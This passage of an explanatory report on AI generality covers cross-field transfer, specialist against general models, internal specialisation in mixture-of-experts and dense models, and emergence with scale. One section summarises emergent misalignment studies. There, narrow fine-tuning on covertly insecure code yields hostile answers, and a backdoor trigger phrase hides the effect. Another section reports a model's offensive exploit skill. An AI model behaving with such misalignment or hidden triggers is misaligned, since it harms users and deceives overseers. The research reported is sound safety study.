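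For the mathematics run, that gives a transfer ratio to programming of about 3. Competition algebra is unlikely to teach programming three times as well as it teaches algebra, so it is more likely that the model had learned to program in pretraining but used the skill badly until reinforcement learning, of almost any kind, made it answer more carefully. Yin and colleagues also found that most of the gains in mathematics and code were in place after only 1,000 prompts, which is consistent with this explanation. An analysis of the errors on the mathematics test ruled out the possibility that the model had merely learned to format its answers.

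Training in the field itself made almost no difference in mathematics, but it made a large one in conversation. The mathematics run raised the model's win rate on a test of open-ended replies from 4.3% to 29.9%, while the conversation run raised it to 61.2%. A model trained on 46 times as many prompts with checkable answers reached only 30.3%.

Other studies disagree about which fields transfer well. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave small models the same amount of reinforcement learning in one of six fields and measured the effect on the others. Training on questions about tables raised accuracy at predicting what programs do by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised it by 5.0 points. Mathematics was among the fields that transferred least overall.

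Their explanation starts from what one training step does. Let θ be the model's parameters, Lⱼ its loss on field j, and gᵢ the gradient for field i, meaning the direction in which the loss on that field rises fastest. A small step of size η against gᵢ changes the loss on field j by

Lⱼ(θ − ηgᵢ) − Lⱼ(θ) ≈ −η⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩.

The inner product ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so a training step that improves field i also improves field j. When the gradients are at right angles, the step has no effect on field j, and when they are opposed, it makes field j worse. Yang and colleagues found that the gradient for tables pointed the same way as those for science, logic and program prediction. The gradients for mathematics and programming aligned weakly or negatively with the others, and aligned worst with each other. The researchers suspect that the models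 had already seen so much mathematics and code in pretraining that further training improved each already strong skill in ways specific to that skill.

The formula holds only for small steps, and it does not account for some transfer. A training schedule that gave mathematics and programming less than an equal share produced better average scores on both than an equal split did.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about mathematics. Of the four fields it compares, mathematics transferred best. Training on it helped in all three others and raised general reasoning by 25.9 points, while training on database queries made mathematics slightly worse. These figures are mathematical guarantees about accuracy, which can differ from measured accuracy, and the fields also differ between the studies. If Yang and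 colleagues are right about saturation, transfer also depends on what each model had already learned, so there may be no fixed ranking of fields.

All these models are small, from under 2 billion to 14 billion parameters. The experiments show that transfer happens but is very uneven. They can't show how much of a leading model's skill in a field comes from transfer rather than training in that field, when the model has already had reinforcement learning in dozens of fields.

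### Specialists against generalists

Leading companies don't publish experiments of this kind on their largest models, so people often base their arguments on contests between a system built for one field and a general one.

The usual example from finance, now outdated, is a 50-billion-parameter model that Bloomberg, the financial data company, built for its own trade and described in *BloombergGPT* (2023). Bloomberg specialised the model by training it on a very large collection of financial documents mixed with general text. *FinGPT* (2023) puts the training set at 708 billion tokens and the cost at $2.67 million. Within months, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared Bloomberg's model with GPT-4, which OpenAI had not built for finance, and included small models tuned for single tasks.

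| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of news and posts | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Answering chains of questions about financial reports | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

The generalist beat the expensive specialist on three of the four tasks, by a wide margin where the work involved numerical reasoning. The cheap specialists remained competitive on narrow, fixed tasks, but their performance depended heavily on training with similar text. The small model that scored 82.7 at finding names had trained on similar agreements, while the same kind of model trained on ordinary text scored 17.2.

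This episode does not show that financial data was irrelevant, although people cite it as proof. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training data, and GPT-4 had also been post-trained on human preferences. Specialised data did help BloombergGPT, even though a stronger general model later overtook it. BloombergGPT did well against general models of its own generation, which scored between 51 and 53 on the sentiment task, and one of those models had more than three times as many parameters.

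Programming contests are a better-documented case. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three of the company's systems. The first, o1, was a general reasoning model. OpenAI made the second, o1-ioi, from o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It trained the model further with reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, then added a strategy that engineers had designed by hand. For each part of a problem, the system generated 10,000 candidate programs, ran them on test inputs the model had written, grouped the programs that behaved alike, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs. The third system, o3, was a later general model without a hand-designed strategy.

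On CodeForces, a contest site that rates its players, o1 scored 1673. With the extra training, o1-ioi scored 1807, and the hand-made strategy raised that to 2214. An early version of o3 scored 2724. At the olympiad, o1-ioi earned 213 points out of 600 under the contest's rules, around the middle of the field. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems with the same limit on submissions, and it earned 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

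About three quarters of the specialist's lead over o1 on CodeForces (407 points of 541) therefore came from the software around the model. The general model o3 then learned a version of the same technique. When a solution was hard to check, it would often write a slow but simple program for the same problem and compare the two outputs. The specialised technique was still needed, but o3 learned it in training instead of having engineers supply it.

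The comparison does not control for several factors. OpenAI trained o3 with much more computation than o1, and the version tested on the olympiad problems had newer data. OpenAI also still generated about 1,000 candidate solutions for each problem and used a simple rule to choose 50. The paper doesn't disclose how much of o3's reinforcement learning was on programming, so "general" describes the model's intended use and may not describe its training.

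At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two systems from Google DeepMind together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) describes how they worked. People first translated the problems into formal language. AlphaProof, which had practised on millions of formal problems, then searched for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, using a language model that proposed constructions and a symbolic engine that deduced their consequences. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated variants and trained on them during the contest, according to *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025). The geometry problem took 19 seconds and some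 of the others took up to three days, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

In 2025 a version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Maginative reported that it worked in ordinary language and within the students' time limit. A model from OpenAI solved the same five problems for the same score. Neither model used the formal language, human translators or separate geometry engine of the earlier approach.

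It is less clear how general the winning systems were. The programmer Simon Willison, in a 2025 note on the Gemini result, called Google's entry a "custom research model", and a custom model may have had a great deal of extra mathematical training. The problems also differed between the two years, and the later systems benefited from a year of progress in the underlying models. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 were not purely specialised, since both used language models, and AlphaGeometry 2's was based on Gemini.

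In each of these contests the generalist was a newer or stronger system, so none of them compares a specialist with a generalist that had the same starting model and the same budget. The closest comparison is between o1 and o1-ioi without its hand-made strategy, where the model with specialised training rated 134 points higher. Specialising a model improves its performance in the chosen field, but so far the next general model has tended to bring a larger improvement.

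### Cyber skill in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general language model, in April 2026 and restricted access to it because of its skill at computer security. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. They write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities", and that the skill followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

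If that is right, it is the most striking known case of transfer in a leading model. Outside testers support the claim that the skill is real. The UK government's AI Security Institute called the model a step up in a field where performance was already improving quickly. In controlled tests, when given explicit instructions and network access, the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. It could not do so reliably against well-defended ones, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Epoch AI, which gathered about fifteen public cyber benchmarks, judged the model a major advance at turning flaws into attacks.

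The evidence about where the skill came from is mostly Anthropic's word. Carlini and colleagues say that the model was not "explicitly" trained for it, which is compatible with security exercises somewhere in a large collection of programming tasks, and with any amount of writing on security in the pretraining data. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news summary, overstates this claim by saying that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. Millidge (2026), in *Thoughts on Claude Mythos*, doubts the official account. He thinks targeted reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results is the more likely cause, since the gains were so large in security and software engineering in particular. He infers this from the pattern of scores and has no more access to the training data than anyone else outside the company.

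Both accounts may be partly true, because bug fixing and security are closely related. Repairing the calendar program and looking for a security flaw both involve finding the input that breaks unfamiliar code, and Carlini and colleagues say that the same improvements made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. Transfer from bug fixing to security would be impressive, but poor evidence that bug fixing improves tax advice. Only Anthropic could settle the matter, by training copies of the same starting model with and without security material and comparing the results.

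### The case for piecemeal improvement

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has led AI research at Google and Baidu, thinks outsiders overestimate how much ability models gain without targeted training. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* he grants that training on the public web gave language models far wider knowledge than earlier systems had. But developers have now used nearly all of the open web. To make a model good at a particular programming language, or at an area of medicine or finance, they have to find or generate data for that subject, clean it and remove duplicates. To make it good at using a web browser, they build simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks repeatedly. People need far less text and practice, and they generalise further.

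Ng expects laborious, piece-by-piece work and a limited amount of generalisation to keep progress rapid.

The heavy spending on training for particular industries, which Epoch AI counted towards its contingent explanation, supports his view to a degree. But it is evidence that transfer is incomplete, not that it is absent, and the experiments on small models had already suggested this. At the invented ratio of 0.25, direct practice in accounting brings four times as much improvement as the spillover from another field, so a developer who wants the best possible results in accounting will still pay for accounting tasks. It would stop paying only if the ratio came close to 1.

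Companies also sell variants of their leading models for single fields. The best-known example is OpenAI's Codex series for programming, which added GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. These variants suggest that extra training in one field still helps even when the starting model is strong. They offer little support for a future of separate narrow systems, since each gets most of its ability from a general model, much as o1-ioi did from o1. Epoch AI regards them as exceptions in a market where developers at least try to make models that do everything.

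Separate specialist systems have lasted longest where the input is unlike ordinary text. In *Does one large model rule them all?*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, Raghu, Schmidt and Zaharia give the example of self-driving cars, which have separate components for detecting objects and planning a route. Chess engines and protein-structure predictors such as DeepMind's AlphaFold are also separate systems that learned from positions or molecules. A language model learns little of what these systems learn from pretraining on the web, so a short round of further training has less to bring out.

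### Narrow training with broad effects on behaviour

Training on one task can also change a model's behaviour in almost every area without making it more capable. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. None of the examples concerned ethics, politics or AI.

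They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile to human interests. These included suggestions of dangerous acts for bored users and claims that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was lower on a wider set of questions, and the effect was weaker in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. A later version of the work, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports rates of up to 50% in some models.

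A control model fine-tuned on secure code stayed normal, so fine-tuning on code alone did not cause the misalignment. In another control, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a lesson on computer security. That model also stayed normal. Its training examples implied that the assistant was helping a teacher, while the original examples implied that it was quietly harming someone who trusted it. The researchers could also hide the effect by training a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. Its answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned almost only when the phrase was present.

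Other groups soon found the same effect without training on code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters.

The leading explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on covertly harmful answers makes one of the nastier kinds more likely in every context. OpenAI researchers tested this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They separated a model's internal activity into patterns and found one that was strongly active on text about morally dubious characters. Strengthening that pattern in an ordinary model produced misaligned answers,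 and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them.

In these cases, fine-tuning changed how the models tended to use abilities they already had, rather than transferring skill from one field to another. The models did not learn medicine from insecure code, and they could have written a villain's lines before the fine-tuning. A tendency evidently takes much less training to change than a skill, since the OpenAI researchers brought a misaligned model back to normal with a few hundred harmless examples.

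## Division of labour inside a single model

A language model with very general behaviour may still have specialised parts, just as a general hospital treats almost any illness through departments that each do a few things. Test scores and training experiments show how broad a model's behaviour is, but not whether the same machinery produces all of it.

Researchers have looked for specialised parts both in models that designers divided up in advance and in ordinary models, where any division has to arise during training.

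### How a mixture-of-experts model works

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers that update it. Each layer contains a feed-forward network, which processes each vector separately. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token goes through all of this network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces it with many smaller networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token.

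A component called the router makes the choice. It multiplies the token's vector by a table of learned weights to get one score for each expert, then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The k experts with the highest weights run, and the layer combines their outputs:

y = Σ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the top k experts.

Here x is the token's vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and G(x)ᵢ is the weight the router gave that expert. The next layer has its own experts and router, so the selection starts again. The open model Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each layer and runs 8 of them for each token, which allows about 1.4 trillion combinations per layer.

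Mixture-of-experts models can have many parameters but save computation by using only a fraction of them on each token. Each expert is a slice of one layer, and it may or may not specialise in anything a person would recognise. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts, which learn together with the router. Developers often add a penalty during training that pushes the router to use all the experts about equally.

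### What the experts divide by

*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that three open models used largely the same experts across subjects, although the name "expert" suggests that some would handle law and others chemistry. The study grouped MMLU exam questions into nine fields and, for each pair of fields, compared the lists of most-used experts in a layer. On average, about 87% of the experts on at least one list were on both. In the layers described in detail, a "standing committee" of two to five experts took between 30% and 70% of the routing weight across all the fields. Committee experts responded to words such as "which", "suppose" and "the", while technical terms went to many different experts depending on context.

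The exam format may explain part of this overlap. By default, the researchers recorded the routing only at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions on law and chemistry tend to end the same way. They also suppressed the committee in one layer at a time of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with suppressing other experts. A score of 3% is also far below chance, so the suppression may have disrupted how the model answers more than what it knows.

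The mathematics of routing gives reason to doubt that experts follow human categories. A router only multiplies a vector by fixed weights, so tokens with similar vectors go to similar experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) argue in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that experts therefore divide up whatever the vectors already distinguish. In the deeper layers of the models they studied, unrelated inputs activated almost the same experts. Specialisation also depends on the router's design. According to the survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), routers that route a whole input at once tend to group experts by topic, while those that route each token separately produce finer divisions, such as parts of speech.

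Some experts do look like subject specialists. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) identifies one that responds to patent and legal citations, and another to joining words such as "and" and "or". It finds a loose order by depth: early experts deal with word forms, middle ones with syntax, deeper ones with knowledge of a field, and the last ones with formatting. An expert may also serve many unrelated narrow topics, a possibility that *RouterInterp* (2026) explores. It would then look unspecialised in any average over a whole subject. Adjusting the routing weights of subject experts has a modest effect. In *What Gets Activated* (2026), three models scored between 1.2 and 5.5 points higher on mathematics and general knowledge when the researchers raised those weights than when they lowered them.

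Much of this disagreement comes from treating the expert as the unit of specialisation. Each expert contains many neurons, small units whose outputs add up to the network's output. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ranks neurons by how much each contributes to the output on different kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine and code, and compares the top 6.25% for each kind. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, and samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

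The neurons for a subject cluster in certain experts, but those experts also contain neurons for other subjects. A router can therefore send medical text to some experts more often than others, even though none of them specialises in medicine. These models do divide labour internally, but "expert" is a misleading name. Neurons also specialise by task format. Multiple-choice and free-writing tasks with the same kind of content shared only about 35% of their top neurons, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples in the same format.

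Zhou and colleagues also tracked the neurons' ranking through training. It kept changing during pretraining but hardly changed during post-training, when the correlation between one saved version and the next was above 0.99. This fits the earlier suggestion that reinforcement learning mostly brings out skills a model already has, although the ranking may have changed more during pretraining simply because there was more training between saved versions.

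### Disabling parts of an ordinary model

In a dense model, no router shows which parts are in use, so researchers have borrowed a method from neuroscience. Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its activity when the person reads sentences with its activity when they read strings of non-words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) did the same with language models in *The LLM Language Network*, using 240 of each, all 12 items long. They recorded the activity of every unit in each layer's output vector and selected the units whose response to sentences most exceeded their response to non-words. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 such units, so the top 1% is about 1,300.

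The next step is ablation, which means disabling the selected units and measuring what the model can no longer do. Across ten models, the average score on three sets of language tests was 73%. Disabling the top 1% of language units cut it to 45%, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen units, with three random draws for each model, left it at 71%. Without this random control, the drop might only show that disabling any units lowers a model's scores. On one test, where the model picks the grammatical sentence from a pair, disabling the language units cut Llama-2-13B's score from 85% to 51%, which is about chance. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports a similar contrast on a smaller scale in Llama-3. Disabling neurons linked to verbs changed the part of speech in 46% of cases, compared with 4.5% for random neurons.

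The method worked less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by contrasting hard sums with easy ones, and for social units by contrasting stories about mistaken beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Only three of ten models showed a specialised set for reasoning, and only four showed one for social inference. In Phi-3.5-Mini, disabling the reasoning units cut the score on a mathematics test from 40% to 32%, while disabling random units made little difference. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling the reasoning units did no more damage than disabling random ones. Several of the other models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing even with all their units active, so disabling units could not lower their scores much.

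A later study with larger models and a different method found clearer divisions. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, gave 46 tasks to six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each problem had a twin with a small change that altered the answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, the researchers multiplied the difference in its activity between the twins by the sensitivity of the answer to that neuron. They took the top 0.1% for each task, replaced the activity of those neurons with their activity on the twin problem, and tested the model on every other task. The average losses of accuracy, in percentage points, were:

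| Neurons disabled | Loss on other tasks in the same field | Loss on tasks in other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The contrast within fields partly reflects how similar some of the tasks are. Nine of the 20 formal tasks are arithmetic, and some present the same kind of sum in digits and in words. Shared vocabulary may also contribute, since social problems mention people and physical ones mention objects. If vocabulary were the whole explanation, though, GPT-2, an old model that could not do the reasoning tasks, should have shown the finer divisions too, but it showed only a split between language and everything else.

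The two studies seem to disagree about language, probably because they selected units differently. In the first, a model without its language units could not do any task presented in words, while in the second, models without their language neurons made grammatical errors but still reasoned well. Comparing sentences with non-words identifies the units a model needs to process any sentence, whereas comparing "the key is" with "the keys are" identifies the few neurons that handle subject-verb agreement. Which units count as the "language part" of a model therefore depends on the comparison researchers use to find them.

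Han and colleagues suggest that divisions arise because they prevent interference. If two skills use the same neurons, training that improves one tends to disturb the other. The transfer formula in the previous section also implies that separation prevents interference, since two fields that depend on entirely different parameters have gradients at right angles.

### A shared workspace inside the model

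Global workspace theory proposes that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel and makes a small amount of information available to all of them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for a counterpart in Claude, mainly in Sonnet 4.5.

They started from information that the model could put into words. For each layer ℓ, they estimated how a small change in a token's vector affects the final vectors at that position and later ones:

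J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and the average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a vector by J_ℓ, and then by the matrix the model uses to score its next word, gives a ranked list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Averaging over many contexts separates a general tendency to produce a word from the effects of a particular sentence. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens, and they use the term "J-space" for the part of the model's activity that it picks out. Typically about 25 of the lens's word directions are active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

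When the model is asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the predicted answer on 70% of 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5. The researchers also split the representation of the unspoken word into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials, although that part held only 10% to 15% of the variation. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented it from acting through the J-space.

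In a workspace, many different operations must be able to use the same information. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, as predicted. But such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Information in the J-space is thus widely available, but either some operations bypass it or the lens doesn't capture all the information they use.

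Some of the model's work depends little on the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space after the model had read a Spanish passage, the model named a French author but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. They also removed the ten most active J-space directions at each token while the model did 14 kinds of task. Performance barely fell on multiple-choice exams and sentiment judgements. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero under the heaviest version of the removal, and translation and summarising fell below the level of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The removal hurt school arithmetic much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

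Gurnee and colleagues limit their claim to these functions. They have not shown that the rest of the model consists of self-contained modules, and they take no position on whether Claude has experiences. The sharing they found happens in one pass through the layers, without the loops that the theory describes in the brain. The lens finds only concepts that a single token can name. Most of the evidence comes from a company studying its own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain theory, questioned the researchers during the work, and the report changed partly in response (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*).

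### From inner parts to future systems

The experiments do not show that specialised neurons are an early version of specialised AI services, or that a workspace is the beginning of a general mind.

Ablation shows that a skill needs a part of the model, but the part may also need the rest of the model to produce the skill. To show that the skill is separate, researchers would also have to show that other skills survive the loss of the part, and that the part still works without the rest. For broad fields, Han and colleagues provide good evidence that other skills survive, but none of these experiments tests whether a part works alone. A harmless ablation doesn't show that the part was unused, since other parts may be able to do the same work. When Zhou and colleagues removed a quarter of the expert neurons from six models, choosing those least important across several fields, the models kept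 91% to 98% of their average performance.

A company could not sell one of these parts as a service, because an expert takes a vector from the middle of the model's calculation and returns another vector, which is useful only to the layers trained with that expert. Removing unneeded neurons only gives a general model that takes less compute to run.

Separate control would also be hardest for closely related skills, which is where people most want it. A developer might want to remove a model's skill at attacking software but keep its skill at repairing it. The clean separations in the table are between fields as distant as grammar and physics. Code, logic and arithmetic all belong to one field in the table, and disabling the neurons for one formal task lowered performance on the others by 32 points on average. Attacking and repairing software are even more closely related, so neurons that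 matter for one may well matter for the other.

The workspace is equally weak evidence that future AI will be general. It helps explain how a model can use one piece of information in many ways, but models that have it still perform unevenly across tasks. Separate neurons for different skills also do not contradict the general factor in test scores, because that factor can appear even when the skills have nothing in common.

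Inner structure could be more useful for predicting transfer. If fields that share neurons get better or worse together during training, developers could use a map of a model's neurons to see which skills need separate training. Researchers could test this by measuring the overlap between two fields, then training the model on one and checking its performance on the other.

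## What "emergent" means, and whether abilities appear suddenly with scale

If general ability arises as models grow, larger models must be able to do things that smaller ones cannot. Researchers often call such abilities emergent, but they use the word in at least four senses, and evidence that an ability is emergent in one sense may not be evidence that it is emergent in the others.

### Four meanings of one word

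In the loosest usage, an ability is emergent if nobody explicitly designed or trained the system to have it. Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview's cyber skill is of this kind. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) lists papers that call numerical understanding, analogical reasoning and legal reasoning emergent on these grounds. "Undesigned" is a clearer word for such abilities.

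The narrow definition of emergence comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022). It requires an ability to be absent in small models and unpredictably present in large ones, which can be called a scale jump. *Emergence* (2025), which follows the idea across the sciences, counts more than 5,500 citations of that paper. According to Krakauer and colleagues, most of the roughly 100 papers in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also equate emergence with abilities that appear abruptly as models or data grow.

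Physicists usually say that something has emerged when a new and much simpler description of a system is enough to predict what it will do, even if nothing happened suddenly. Philip Anderson made this idea famous in a 1972 essay called "More Is Different", and Krakauer and colleagues explain it with fluids. One can describe a fluid by the position and momentum of every molecule, or by a few bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, which predict how the fluid will flow without any reference to the molecules. Wei and colleagues trace their own definition to Anderson's essay, but they keep only the idea that a change in quantity can become a change in kind.

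Finally, people call a property emergent if a whole has it and none of its parts does. A flock of birds steers around an obstacle together, although each bird only avoids hitting its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to them.

The four meanings pick out different facts about the same system:

| Meaning | Three-digit addition | Translation | A team of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undesigned | Nobody programmed the rule for carrying, though the training text contains sums | Nobody trained the model to translate, though the training text contains translations | The agents divide up the work in a way that nobody scripted |
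| Scale jump | Small models fail and larger ones succeed, with no warning in the trend | The same, for the quality of the translations | The team fails with few agents or weak models and suddenly succeeds with more or stronger ones |
| Simpler description | The model contains a general procedure for adding, and not just many memorised sums | The model represents meaning in a form that several languages share | A few variables, such as who passes work to whom, predict the team's results |
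| Property of the whole | No single parameter can add | No single parameter can translate | The team does tasks that its best member cannot do |

The last row is trivially true of addition and translation, just as it is of the gears in a mechanical calculator. It is informative only for the team of agents, where we can compare the team with its best member.

An ability also easily counts as undesigned, because developers design few of a model's individual skills. Establishing how much the training data taught the model directly is harder. Krakauer and colleagues point out that outsiders without access to the data cannot easily tell a general skill from recall of similar examples.

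A simpler description requires evidence from inside the model, which test scores cannot provide. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a computer program that works only once the programmer adds its last control loop. Its performance leaps at that point, but nothing has emerged in the physicist's sense. Their best candidate for emergence in language models is OthelloGPT, which was trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. Even this case is uncertain, because another study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and the evidence that the model uses it to choose legal moves is weak.

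### The evidence for scale jumps

Wei and colleagues collected results from earlier work on five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the input contains a few worked examples followed by a new question, with no further training of the model. For each family, they plotted the score against the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

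Their eight main examples include arithmetic, unscrambling words, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, answering questions in Persian and the broad exam MMLU. On each, the curve stays close to chance, sometimes while training computation grows by several orders of magnitude, and then rises well above it. The models that first scored above chance on some of the tasks were:

| Task | Family | Parameters | Training operations |
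|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, all 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering truthfully where people often hold false beliefs | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Judging the meaning of a word in context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

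Some techniques also helped only in large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering improved results only once models reached about 100 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, and helped only at around 100 billion.

The word-in-context test shows how an ability that appears only at larger scale can mislead people. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault, and proposed building a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later did better than chance with the same general design and about eight times the computation. The failure of all earlier models was therefore poor evidence that the approach could not work.

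The curves show less clearly how sudden the changes were, because each point is a separate model and few models were tested. In the standard example of three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters answered 1% of the questions correctly, one with 13 billion answered 8%, and one with 175 billion answered 80%. Nobody measured a model between 13 and 175 billion, so the rise could have been gradual over that range. Even the smallest model's 1% was above chance, since two three-digit numbers can have about 1,800 different sums and the best blind guess would be right only about once in a thousand tries.

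The threshold for the same task also varies between models. LaMDA needed about five times as much training computation as GPT-3 before its arithmetic improved. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better on 14 tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion scored close to chance, possibly because of better data. Krakauer and colleagues contrast this with phase transitions in physics, such as freezing, where the cause is usually a single quantity like temperature. "Scale" combines parameters, data and computation, and the content of the data also matters.

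### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many scale jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Their argument starts from the smooth fall in loss. Suppose that the loss on each token of the right answer follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

L(N) = (N/c)^α, with α negative.

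Because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, the model gives the right token a probability of

p = e^(−L(N)),

which rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose that an answer has n tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a correct answer is

accuracy ≈ pⁿ.

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

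| Probability that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

If a task has ten steps that must all be right, and errors are independent, a model that improves from 0.50 to 0.80 accuracy per step makes three fifths fewer errors but still fails the whole task nearly nine times in ten. The next improvement, from 0.80 to 0.95, is half as large, but the model now succeeds more often than it fails. A graph of only complete answers therefore looks flat and then rises sharply.

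The same calculation makes the results on three-digit addition look much less dramatic. If each answer had four digits and each digit were one token, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to per-digit probabilities of about 0.32, 0.53 and 0.95. The largest gain also came with the largest increase in size. Errors are not really independent, since the model uses the digits it has already written, including any wrong ones, to predict the next. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this and use the formula only as an approximation.

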